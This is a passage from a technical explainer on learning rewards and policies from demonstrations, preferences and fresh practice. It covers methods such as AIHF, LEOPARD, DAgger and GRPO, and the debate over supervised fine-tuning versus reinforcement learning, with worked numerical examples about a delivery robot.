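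Fitting a reward to demonstrations is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, including the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for any reward that leads to a policy matching the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than for the true reward. Syed and Schapire (2007) showed that a related method can do better than the demonstrator.

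Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, ties the reward to how often people do each thing. If actions have certain effects, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where the sum covers every trajectory the person could have produced. If operators take the corridor 80 times and the hall 20 times, the corridor's total reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it predicts that operators choose at random. The sum is far too long to compute for real driving, so practical algorithms use the agent's own attempts as a sample of the alternatives.

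Robotics researchers Malayandi Palan and colleagues (2019) and Erdem Bıyık and colleagues (2022) combined this kind of inference with comparisons. They used a Bayesian approach, which keeps a probability for each possible reward and updates it with every piece of evidence. Suppose the owner isn't sure whether people care more about scrapes or about delays, and gives each a 50% chance. An operator then demonstrates a slow, clean drive, which they would do with probability 0.8 if scrapes matter more and 0.2 if delays do. The chance that scrapes matter more rises to 80%. Next, a rater prefers a fast clip with a light scrape, a choice they would make with probability 0.3 if scrapes matter more and 0.8 if delays do. The chance that scrapes matter more falls to 60%. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result.

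Li and colleagues note that this robot work was limited to rewards that are weighted sums of carefully selected features, and that its methods had to generate their own questions for people, which takes a lot of resources. According to *MAVRL* (2026), which infers a shared reward from several types of feedback, most work on combining demonstrations and preferences has used the demonstrations mainly as a starting point.

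### A reward that has to pass two tests

The main neural-network version of joint fitting comes from *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, the 2024 paper in which Li and colleagues describe text as a sequence of decisions. They call their method AIHF, for Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback. Leaving out discounting, it adjusts the weights θ of a reward network to maximise

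$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)\sim P}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau^+)-R_\theta(\tau^-)\big)\Big].$$

D is the set of demonstrations and P the set of labelled pairs. The first part looks like behavioural cloning, except that π_θ is the policy that maximises the reward R_θ minus the usual KL penalty for moving away from a starting policy. The second part is the standard Bradley-Terry fit. The reward therefore has to predict the raters' choices, and a policy trained on it has to act as the demonstrators did. The weight w₁ sets how much the demonstrations count.

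This is a two-level problem, because judging one reward properly would mean training a whole policy on it. Li and colleagues alternate between the levels instead:

1. Train the policy for a while on the current reward, for example with PPO.
2. Draw one demonstration, one fresh attempt by the policy and one labelled pair.
3. Adjust the reward network to fit them slightly better, then return to step 1.

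The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient

$$w_1\big(\nabla R(\tau_{\text{demo}})-\nabla R(\tau_{\text{policy}})\big)+\big(1-\sigma(R(\tau^+)-R(\tau^-))\big)\big(\nabla R(\tau^+)-\nabla R(\tau^-)\big).$$

Each update raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's own attempt. It also raises the reward of the preferred clip and lowers that of the rejected one. A comparison has little effect if the reward already explains it. If the preferred clip leads by 2 points, its update is multiplied by 0.12, compared with 0.5 when the two clips are level. The effect of the demonstrations shrinks as the policy comes to match the demonstrators. Suppose demonstrators give answer A 90% of the time and the policy gives it 70% of the time. On average, the demonstration part of the update pushes A's reward up with a strength of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Once the policy also reaches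 90%, the two terms cancel.

Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K if the reward is smooth and the environment is well behaved. The procedure therefore approaches a stationary point, though not necessarily the best possible reward.

Step 2 needs fresh attempts by the policy. Direct AIHF, a simpler variant, can run on stored data alone. It drops the reward network and adds a weighted cloning term to the direct preference optimisation loss.

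### Ninety demonstrations against eight comparisons

The effect of joint fitting is easiest to see with one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. The numbers are illustrative, and the formulas come from the one-step analysis by Li and colleagues, with β set to 1.

Suppose 90 of 100 demonstrations give A, but A wins only 2 of 10 comparisons. In the sequential pipeline, the clone has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, while the comparisons give odds of 1 to 4. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the two, so the final odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 and the policy gives A 69% of the time. The ten comparisons affect the policy as much as a thousand in the same proportion would.

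With joint fitting, demonstrating A and choosing A over B are the same kind of event, so every demonstration and every comparison counts as one vote:

$$\pi(A)=\frac{90+2}{100+10}\approx 84\%.$$

If the demonstrators are right and the comparisons came from a careless rater, 84% is closer to the target. But the owner should first ask why the demonstrations and comparisons differ so much. If people favoured A nine times in ten, the chance of A winning two or fewer of ten comparisons would be less than one in a million. The demonstrators may be giving A out of habit although people prefer B, in which case pooling the votes would hide the problem.

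The paper's example is closer to ordinary noise. A and B are equally good, and the demonstrations split 50 to 50 but the comparisons split 6 to 4. A split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 happens by chance about three times in four. The sequential pipeline produces A 60% of the time, and joint fitting produces it 51% of the time. Favoring A does no harm here because both responses earn the same reward, but the same noise would do harm where the choice affects the reward.

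In the opposite case, the demonstrations split 500 to 500, because the operators don't notice the difference or can't control it, and A wins 95 of 100 comparisons. The clone's odds are even, so the sequential pipeline chooses A 95% of the time. Joint fitting chooses it only (500 + 95)/(1,000 + 100), or 54%, of the time, because the 1,000 demonstrations outweigh the 100 comparisons even though they show no preference between the options.

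Fitting one reward to demonstrations and comparisons together helps when both measure the same thing and one of them is scarce, but it limits the policy's performance when the demonstrators are mediocre and the comparisons are reliable.

Joint fitting can also recover responses that the clone never gives. Li and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 possible responses. They used about 2,000 demonstrations, which left out the last few responses, and 200 comparisons for every pair of responses. The sequential policy never gave the missing responses and gave the others too often. The jointly fitted policy did not have this problem, because the comparisons alone could raise the probability of the missing responses.

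### How much should a demonstration count?

One vote per demonstration is only a default. In the two-response case, the general formula is

$$\pi(A)=\frac{w_1\,p_D+p_P}{w_1+1},$$

where p_D is A's share of the demonstrations and p_P its share of the comparisons. In both cases above, there were ten times as many demonstrations as comparisons, so pooling by counts means w₁ = 10. Lower weights give these results:

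| Weight w₁ | 90 of 100 demonstrations, 2 of 10 comparisons | 500 of 1,000 demonstrations, 95 of 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 54% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 91% |
| 0 | 20% | 95% |

No single weight works well in both columns. A weight of 0.1 nearly fixes the problem when the demonstrators are mediocre, but in the other case it makes ten comparisons outweigh a hundred demonstrations.

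The sequential pipeline also has a setting, β, that balances the signals. Raising β from 1 to 2 halves the effect of the comparisons on the log odds. In the first case, the policy then gives A 82% of the time, almost as often as with joint fitting. Part of the difference between the methods therefore depends on how well each is tuned.

The fit can also estimate how reliable the demonstrators are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes methods that assume all demonstrators share a reward but give each a separate level of noise or confidence. Between responses A and B, a demonstrator with confidence b gives A with probability σ(b(R(A) − R(B))). In the 500-to-500 case, a confidence of 0 fits the demonstrations perfectly, so they no longer affect the reward and A stays at 95%. In the 90-to-2 case, the best b is negative, as if the demonstrators were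 avoiding what they want, which is a clear sign that something is wrong with the data. Testing such a model requires choices by the same demonstrators in many situations, because with a single pair of responses the model can always fit by adjusting b.

A more direct check is to mix some of the operators' clips with the robot's own and ask raters to compare them. If raters prefer the operator's clip in 45 of 50 operator-robot pairs, a high w₁ is justified. If they prefer it in only 25, a high w₁ would pull the robot towards driving that raters consider no better than its own.

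### Language models and simulated runners

Li and colleagues tested small language models from the Pythia family, in three sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on conversations from the Anthropic-HH preference dataset. Joint fitting ended with higher scores than the sequential pipeline at every size. The table gives scores for the one-billion-parameter model, trained with 10,000 demonstrations.

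| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Sequential pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Joint fitting (AIHF) | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the comparisons raised the sequential pipeline's score by 0.19 and the joint method's by only 0.02. The joint method scored higher with half the comparisons than the sequential pipeline did with all of them, as we would expect from the voting argument when comparisons are scarce. These scores are averages over three runs, with a variation of about 0.1.

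However, the demonstrations were 10,000 responses that raters had preferred in the same dataset, in which a language model had written both options. The demonstrations and comparisons therefore reflected the same raters' taste, which is the best case for pooling them. A separate seven-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, scored the answers, so human readers might judge them differently.

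The larger test used a seven-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. The researchers' hardware couldn't run the full method with PPO, so they replaced the policy step with rounds of direct preference optimisation on new answers scored by the learned reward. The starting model averaged 59.5% across six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, compared with 63.2% for direct preference optimisation, 64.3% for Direct AIHF and 64.8% for the full method. More than half of the full method's 1.6-point lead over direct preference optimisation came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The six tests have fixed answers, so they don't measure whether people prefer the model's responses.

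Li and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The jointly fitted model did so 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% for one fitted only to comparisons. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. The jointly fitted model was about one point worse on ordinary and difficult chat.

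The researchers varied w₁, the weight on the demonstrations, only for Direct AIHF. The average score on the six tests rose as the weight shrank, from 63.5% at 0.01 to 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. Pooling by counts would have meant a weight of about 3.4. The weights may be this small partly because the log probability of a whole answer can be hundreds of times larger than the loss on one comparison.

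In the robot experiments, the data came from a simulated agent at different stages of its training. Its best stage supplied the demonstrations and its weaker stages the comparisons. These are the average returns:

| Task | Rejected behaviour | Preferred behaviour | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

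On all three tasks, joint fitting did better than both the sequential pipeline and Inverse Preference Learning, although it started from a random policy and they started from a clone. The table suggests that the sequential pipeline did worse because its reward model was trained only on behaviour worse than the demonstrations, but was then used to improve a good clone. The joint reward was also trained on the demonstrations. In every task the demonstrators were better than anything the raters compared, so the experiments did not test the case that should worry the owner most, where some of the compared behaviour is as good as the demonstrations or better.

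### Adding failures to the demonstrations

People also produce failed drives, and a method that fits one reward to everything can use them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, turn each kind of evidence into a ranking. Good demonstrations rank above the agent's own attempts, and the agent's attempts rank above failed demonstrations. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations among themselves, those rankings go in too, and each preference is a ranking of two clips. The probability that trajectory τ comes out above everything ranked below it is

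$$\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'<\tau}e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model when a trajectory is ranked above only one other. If a demonstration has a total reward of 3 and three attempts by the robot have total rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the probability that the demonstration ranks above all three attempts is 76%. The algorithm, LEOPARD, alternates between fitting the reward to all the rankings and training the agent on that reward.

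LEOPARD ranks a good demonstration above everything the agent does, now or later, so it shares the weakness of the automatic labels in Breakout. In Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, the demonstrations stop influencing training once the policy matches them.

Brown and colleagues simulated all the feedback in four environments and ran each condition 16 times. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the good demonstrations, and agents trained to minimise it supplied the failures. When the researchers added a type of feedback, they used less of the others. The table shows final scores. The two older methods are at the bottom, and their scores are the best from four training lengths.

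| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, preferences and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
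| Inverse reinforcement learning, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, good demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

Fitting preferences and good demonstrations together, as LEOPARD does, worked far better than using them in sequence in all four environments. However, the sequential baseline looks weak. It did worse everywhere than inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations alone, scoring −766 in Ant against 1,780, so the second stage seems to have undone what the first had learned. In Cliff Walking, the baseline scored 1 even after the researchers removed 7 of its 16 runs for extremely low scores. They removed 2 of LEOPARD's runs for the same reason. The comparison did not include the more common pipeline of refining a cloned policy with preferences.

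With LEOPARD, training on preferences and good demonstrations together did better than training on good demonstrations alone in two environments and worse in the other two. Failed demonstrations clearly helped only in Cliff Walking, where the agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. The paper's text describes the mix of all three types of data as the best there, but its table lists 514 for that mix and 883 for good and failed demonstrations without preferences.

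The kind of failure may help explain the poor results elsewhere. An agent trained to run as badly as possible shows behaviour that no learner would drift into, while stepping off the cliff is a mistake the learner needs to avoid. The delivery robot's failures are near misses at the door, so they may be more useful than most of the failures in these tests. Theory gives some support for including imperfect behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* cites earlier results that suboptimal demonstrations can shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, and that combining failures with successes can also reduce ambiguity about the reward.

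### Keeping every reward that fits

Kim and colleagues work with that set directly and need no fresh attempts. A policy's total reward is the reward of each state and action multiplied by how often the policy visits it, so it is linear in the rewards. Both kinds of evidence then become linear inequalities. Leaving out the corrections for limited data, these are

$$r\cdot d_E\ \ge\ r\cdot d-\epsilon_g\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\cdot\psi(\tau^+)\ \ge\ r\cdot\psi(\tau^-)-\epsilon_r.$$

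The vector r lists the reward of every state and action, d_E the demonstrator's discounted visits, d those of any other policy, and ψ(τ) those in a single trajectory τ. The left inequality requires the demonstrator to be within ε_g of the best policy. The right one requires each preferred trajectory to score at least as well as the rejected one, with slack ε_r. Linear programming, a standard way to optimise under such constraints, can then be used to search the rewards that satisfy both.

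The set still contains useless rewards, such as one that is zero everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that gives the largest gap between the demonstrator's score and that of a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. Comparisons also help, especially if raters say how much better one trajectory is than another, because a reward of zero everywhere can't produce the required gap between them.

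The method doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for how people choose. But every comparison has to satisfy its inequality, so careless answers are harmful. If a rater accidentally prefers a crash to a perfect drive and the true gap is 10 points, the true reward stays in the set only if the slack is at least 10, and with that much slack most of the correct answers rule out very little. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the correct answers can outweigh the same mistake.

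Kim and colleagues prove that the error in the demonstrator's optimality shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, apart from terms that depend on the slack and on how early the recordings stop. They also give a bound for new comparisons, under which a reward from the set violates the slack on at most 3.2% of new pairs, given 1,440 comparisons and 95% confidence. This bound looks too optimistic because the proof treats the reward as fixed before anyone collects the answers. A reward chosen to fit those answers can still be wrong about situations that none of the clips showed.

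The experiments used random problems with ten states and two actions, where one action always earned 1.0 and the other 0.9. The researchers measured how closely the best policy under the learned reward matched the best policy under the true one, over 200 runs for each amount of data. With demonstrations alone, linear programming generally did better than an earlier maximum-likelihood method. Adding comparisons improved its results further, and comparisons that stated the size of the difference helped more than plain choices did. In the test with comparisons only, the simulated raters always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, so the results don't show what happens when raters make mistakes. The researchers also didn't compare their combined method with a maximum-likelihood fit to both signals.

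The calculation is manageable when the problem has few states or when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. Kim and colleagues leave the use of neural networks on larger problems to future work. To use the method now, the robot's owner would have to sort each camera picture into one of a few situations, such as "in the hall", "at the door, too far left" and "touching the frame".

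## When to collect fresh behaviour

A better reward lets an agent learn more from a log, but the log still contains only the behaviour that was recorded. As training changes the policy, the agent does things that nobody has recorded or judged.

Suppose the robot in the labelled clips went through a door at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second, and raters usually preferred the faster clip because the robot hesitated in the slow ones. A reward model fitted to those answers learns that faster is better, so a policy trained on it may go through the door at 1.2 metres per second, a speed no rater saw. More answers about the old clips would strengthen the error, but 20 comparisons between new clips of fast passes and clips of moderate ones could correct it.

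Pessimism and KL penalties avoid this problem by keeping the policy close to the log, which also limits how much it can improve. The alternative is to let the robot drive and collect feedback on what it does. An operator can correct it, raters can compare its latest attempts, or a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. Corrections need the fewest fresh drives because each one contains the right action. Automatic checks take no human time per attempt, but the robot may need thousands of attempts.

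### Corrections on the robot's own drives

The standard method for corrections is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011:

1. Clone the operators' demonstrations.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an operator which command they would have given in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the demonstrations, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

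The new examples show how to recover from the learner's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely do. If the learner drifts towards the left side of the door frame, the next round of training includes images from that position, paired with the operator's steering back to the right.

Collecting fresh behaviour can prevent compounding error. If the operator can always recover from one wrong command with a loss of at most u steps, the expected loss over a task of H steps is on the order of uεH, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. With an error rate of 0.1%, 600 steps and a u of 5, that comes to 3 steps, compared with 360 under the old worst-case bound for cloning, εH².

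That comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, since Foster and colleagues showed that cloning's error also avoids growing with the square of the horizon when the demonstrator is consistent and the network is capable. Corrections are most useful when the log contains no recoveries. For example, in the two look-alike systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, perfect recordings can't show which way to steer back, however many there are, but corrections collected off the expert's path would.

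Step 3 is awkward with a joystick because the operator has to steer a robot that ignores their commands, so they can't see the effect of their steering. A common variant lets the operator take over when they see trouble, steer the robot back and then let go, which records complete recoveries. But people react late, so the seconds before each takeover show driving that the robot shouldn't copy. The owner can delete those seconds, or keep them as examples of what to avoid if the training method uses rewards.

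### New comparisons and automatic checks

New preferences come from raters comparing clips of the current policy instead of old recordings. An owner with time for 1,440 comparisons could split them into four rounds of 360 and retrain after each. BRIDGE's second stage does something similar. Raters who keep seeing new clips can also catch reward hacking early, as in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues.

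Some tasks don't need a rater. A program can run a test suite on code or check the final answer to a mathematics question against the known one, and a sensor at the desk can detect the parcel. Reinforcement learning can then use as many fresh attempts as the computer or robot can produce.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a popular algorithm for this in language models. The model makes a group of attempts, often eight, at the same question. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

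If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens in 92% of groups when the success rate is 1%, but in only 3% when it is 36%, the rate of the clone in the earlier doorway example. Training therefore needs much less practice when it starts from a decent clone.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

Language models can also produce fresh answers and have the existing reward model score them, with no new human judgements. Surprisingly, this usually works better than training directly on the stored preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

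The usual argument for practice is that the learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues point out that this doesn't obviously apply to a language model, which can't take back a token it has written.

The result seems even stranger given information theory, because processing data can lose information about whatever produced the data but can't add any. If 1,440 preferences contain 520 bits about what people want, a reward model fitted to them contains at most 520 bits. A million new answers scored by that model also contain at most 520 bits, since no person has looked at them.

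Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that equal the log probability of an answer under some policy the network can represent. Fitting it to the preferences then amounts to choosing a policy π̂ and setting r(x, y) = log π̂(y | x). The reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, plus a bonus for keeping its answers varied:

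$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The right-hand side is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π equals π̂. Reinforcement learning therefore returns π̂, the policy already encoded in the reward model. Training directly on the preferences would have found the same policy in one step. A similar theorem covers direct preference optimisation with a reference policy. Neither theorem depends on how many preferences there are or how well they cover the possible answers, but both assume that training finds the exact optimum.

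### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which fresh samples did better in practice than recorded ones. In one of these, a 2024 study, Tang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations and concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves.

To test this with fewer confounding differences, Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline and online versions both used direct preference optimisation, with the same settings and starting model. The offline version trained on the stored human preferences. For the online version, the researchers fitted a reward model to the same preferences, sampled 25 new summaries per post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected answers.

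GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged the results. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed roughly the same when the researchers trained both versions on smaller shares of the data. A round of online training with no new human judgements also improved a model that had already been trained offline. A second pass through the stored preferences did not improve it as much.

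One possible explanation is that the offline-trained policy strays too far from the reference policy. Song and colleagues had proved that offline methods need better coverage because they can't control what the policy does outside the stored answers. However, adding a penalty for straying to offline training had not fully closed the gap, and both versions in the new experiments used the same form of regularisation.

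Almost tripling the number of training examples, by adding new posts, barely changed the result. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, as extra digits make a Sudoku easier to solve. If that were the explanation, more samples should have helped.

### Judging is often simpler than doing

The best-supported explanation is that people's preferences often follow a fairly simple rule, while the behaviour that satisfies the rule is complicated. In Swamy and colleagues' example of a maze, a good path reaches the goal without going through a wall, and a model can learn this rule from a modest number of comparisons. A policy has to know the best direction at every junction, and learning that from comparisons would take examples from all over the maze.

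With a reward model, people's answers only have to teach the rule for judging behaviour. Reinforcement learning then works out how to act under that rule, which takes computing time but no more human answers. The reward model tends to settle on a simple rule, so reinforcement learning only searches policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training searches all policies. The equivalence theorem doesn't rule out this difference, because it assumes that both methods have the same set of possibilities open to them.

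Direct preference optimisation contains an implicit reward, but that reward has to be a sum of log probabilities, one for each token. The probability of a good next token depends on everything that could follow it, so the network has to learn something closer to a Q-value than a rule for judging finished answers. In the experiments, ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than models restricted to this token-by-token form, though both started from the same network and used the same data.

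Much smaller reward models were also nearly as good as large ones at choosing the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If this explanation is right, the advantage of fresh samples should disappear when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

| Task | Effect of adding a round of online training to an offline-trained model |
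|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | Clear improvement |
| Summaries of two words | About 1 percentage point at most |
| Ordinary summaries, scored by ROUGE-L | No improvement |

A two-word summary has hardly any sequence to plan, so knowing which summaries are good is almost the same as knowing what to write. ROUGE-L measures how many of a summary's words appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. A judge must know the reference to apply this score, and anyone who knows it can copy it out.

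Both results fit the prediction, but the first may have other causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o provided both the training preferences and the final evaluations. The ROUGE-L test is more convincing because another pass of offline training still raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached their limit. All the experiments tested fairly small models on summarization.

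The advantage should also vanish with unlimited preferences, since they would determine the right behaviour everywhere. Swamy and colleagues expect it to grow on tasks that need longer planning, but they did not test this. The delivery robot would be a good test case, because raters can easily recognise a clean pass through the door, while the policy has to find dozens of commands that produce one.

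These experiments show the value of fresh behaviour scored by an existing reward model. They don't measure the effect of having people judge the new samples, which does add information. Both methods are useful to the robot's owner. Scoring new drives with the existing reward model takes no rater time, so it makes sense to try that first and then use human comparisons for drives unlike any in the labelled clips, such as the passes at 1.2 metres per second.

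### Does copying only memorise?

A related debate compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) from automatic checks. Its slogan comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

The researchers used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. In a card game, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved from New York to other cities. After a shared round of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers continued training with one method or the other, using equal computation for both in the changed-rule tests.

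| Test | Shared starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
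| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(The rows with new direction words give the share of correct steps, not of completed routes.)

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while further copying lowered them all. In the card game with new values, reinforcement learning added only three or four points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. Much of the gap between the two methods in that game came from the drop caused by copying.

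Reinforcement learning also depended on the copying stage before it, supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, all the runs on the text card game failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the checking program couldn't use. When the researchers started from a model with too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under new rules. The robot's owner should therefore keep earlier versions of the clone, because the most heavily trained one may be a poor starting point.

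### Better demonstrations close much of the gap

Lin, Sang and colleagues argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that the training prompts caused most of the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model that had learned to answer "up" or "left" solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when told to answer with numbers instead.

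When the researchers then kept the new instructions but scored the answers as if the old words were still correct, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

One remedy was to replace the four direction words with random words in every training example and explain them in the prompt. Another was to train on demonstrations that included written reasoning (chains of thought) as well as the answer. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model. In the last column, jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13, as in the test by Chu and colleagues.

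| Training | Sokoban, ordinary | Sokoban, numbers for directions | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

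Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed directions but did not help with harder puzzles, where the reasoning did. With both varied prompts and reasoning, copying beat reinforcement learning in almost every test. The exception was a Llama model on five-card hands, which scored 37% with reinforcement learning and 23% with the best version of copying.

The reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak. With Llama, it solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles it had trained on, so its poor results elsewhere in that game are weak evidence about generalisation. The researchers also used average scores on these same tests to choose which saved version of each model to report.

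The demonstrations with reasoning came from another model that had first been trained with reinforcement learning on each task. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question from that model and kept the correct ones. Although the student model was trained only to imitate these answers, they came from a model that had learned from fresh attempts.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the amount of data matters too. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of other tasks, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those from 33.8 to 43.8. In the usual comparison, copying gets one correct answer per question, while reinforcement learning produces eight attempts per question. The researchers evened this out in steps:

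| Data for copying | Examples | Result on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | About 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| As many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| The same number of attempts, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | As good or better |
| The same number, with 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger one | About 138,000 | Better |

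Adding 98,000 wrong answers helped, perhaps because many contained correct steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and Hou and colleagues think these are what carry over to new tasks.

Some of the original gap may come from how the answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7, while the one trained to copy a larger model's answers scored 1.1. Guessing would score around 10, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the second model's answers. That test alone accounts for almost four points of the gap in the average across 12 tests.

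Other recent work also points to the training conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that some earlier comparisons left out long chains of thought and others trained only briefly. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that accept images, tries to close the generalization gap by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning.

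Copying demonstrations, then, doesn't have to produce memorisation. But in both studies where it matched reinforcement learning, the best demonstrations came from models that had been trained with a reward. Someone with only human demonstrations can still vary the instructions and collect several solutions to each problem, though the results don't show that this would be enough.

### How hard each method pushes

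A formula in a survey, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, helps explain why the source of the demonstrations matters. Supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{y=y_{\text{demo}}\}}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one. Suppose the model would write the demonstrated answer once in a thousand attempts. Its reward is then 1,000, whereas an automatic check would give 1. On average, copying pushes the model towards that answer 1,000 times as hard.

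Training on an answer written by a person is useful when the model would almost never find a good answer by itself, but it can also pull the model far from its earlier abilities just to match that person's wording. Training on answers the model already writes fairly often is much less disruptive. This fits the finding by Hou and colleagues that data from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model transferred better than data from a stronger model.

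The survey describes several ways to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Some methods copy demonstrations until the model's success rate passes a threshold, then switch to reinforcement learning. Others give the model the beginning of a correct answer and let it finish. The robot's owner could similarly have an operator drive the robot to within a metre of the door and let it try the rest, so that more of its attempts succeed.

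### Practice in one environment and success in another

Most of these comparisons involve short problems. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that act over several turns in five simulated environments: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often an untrained model succeeded.

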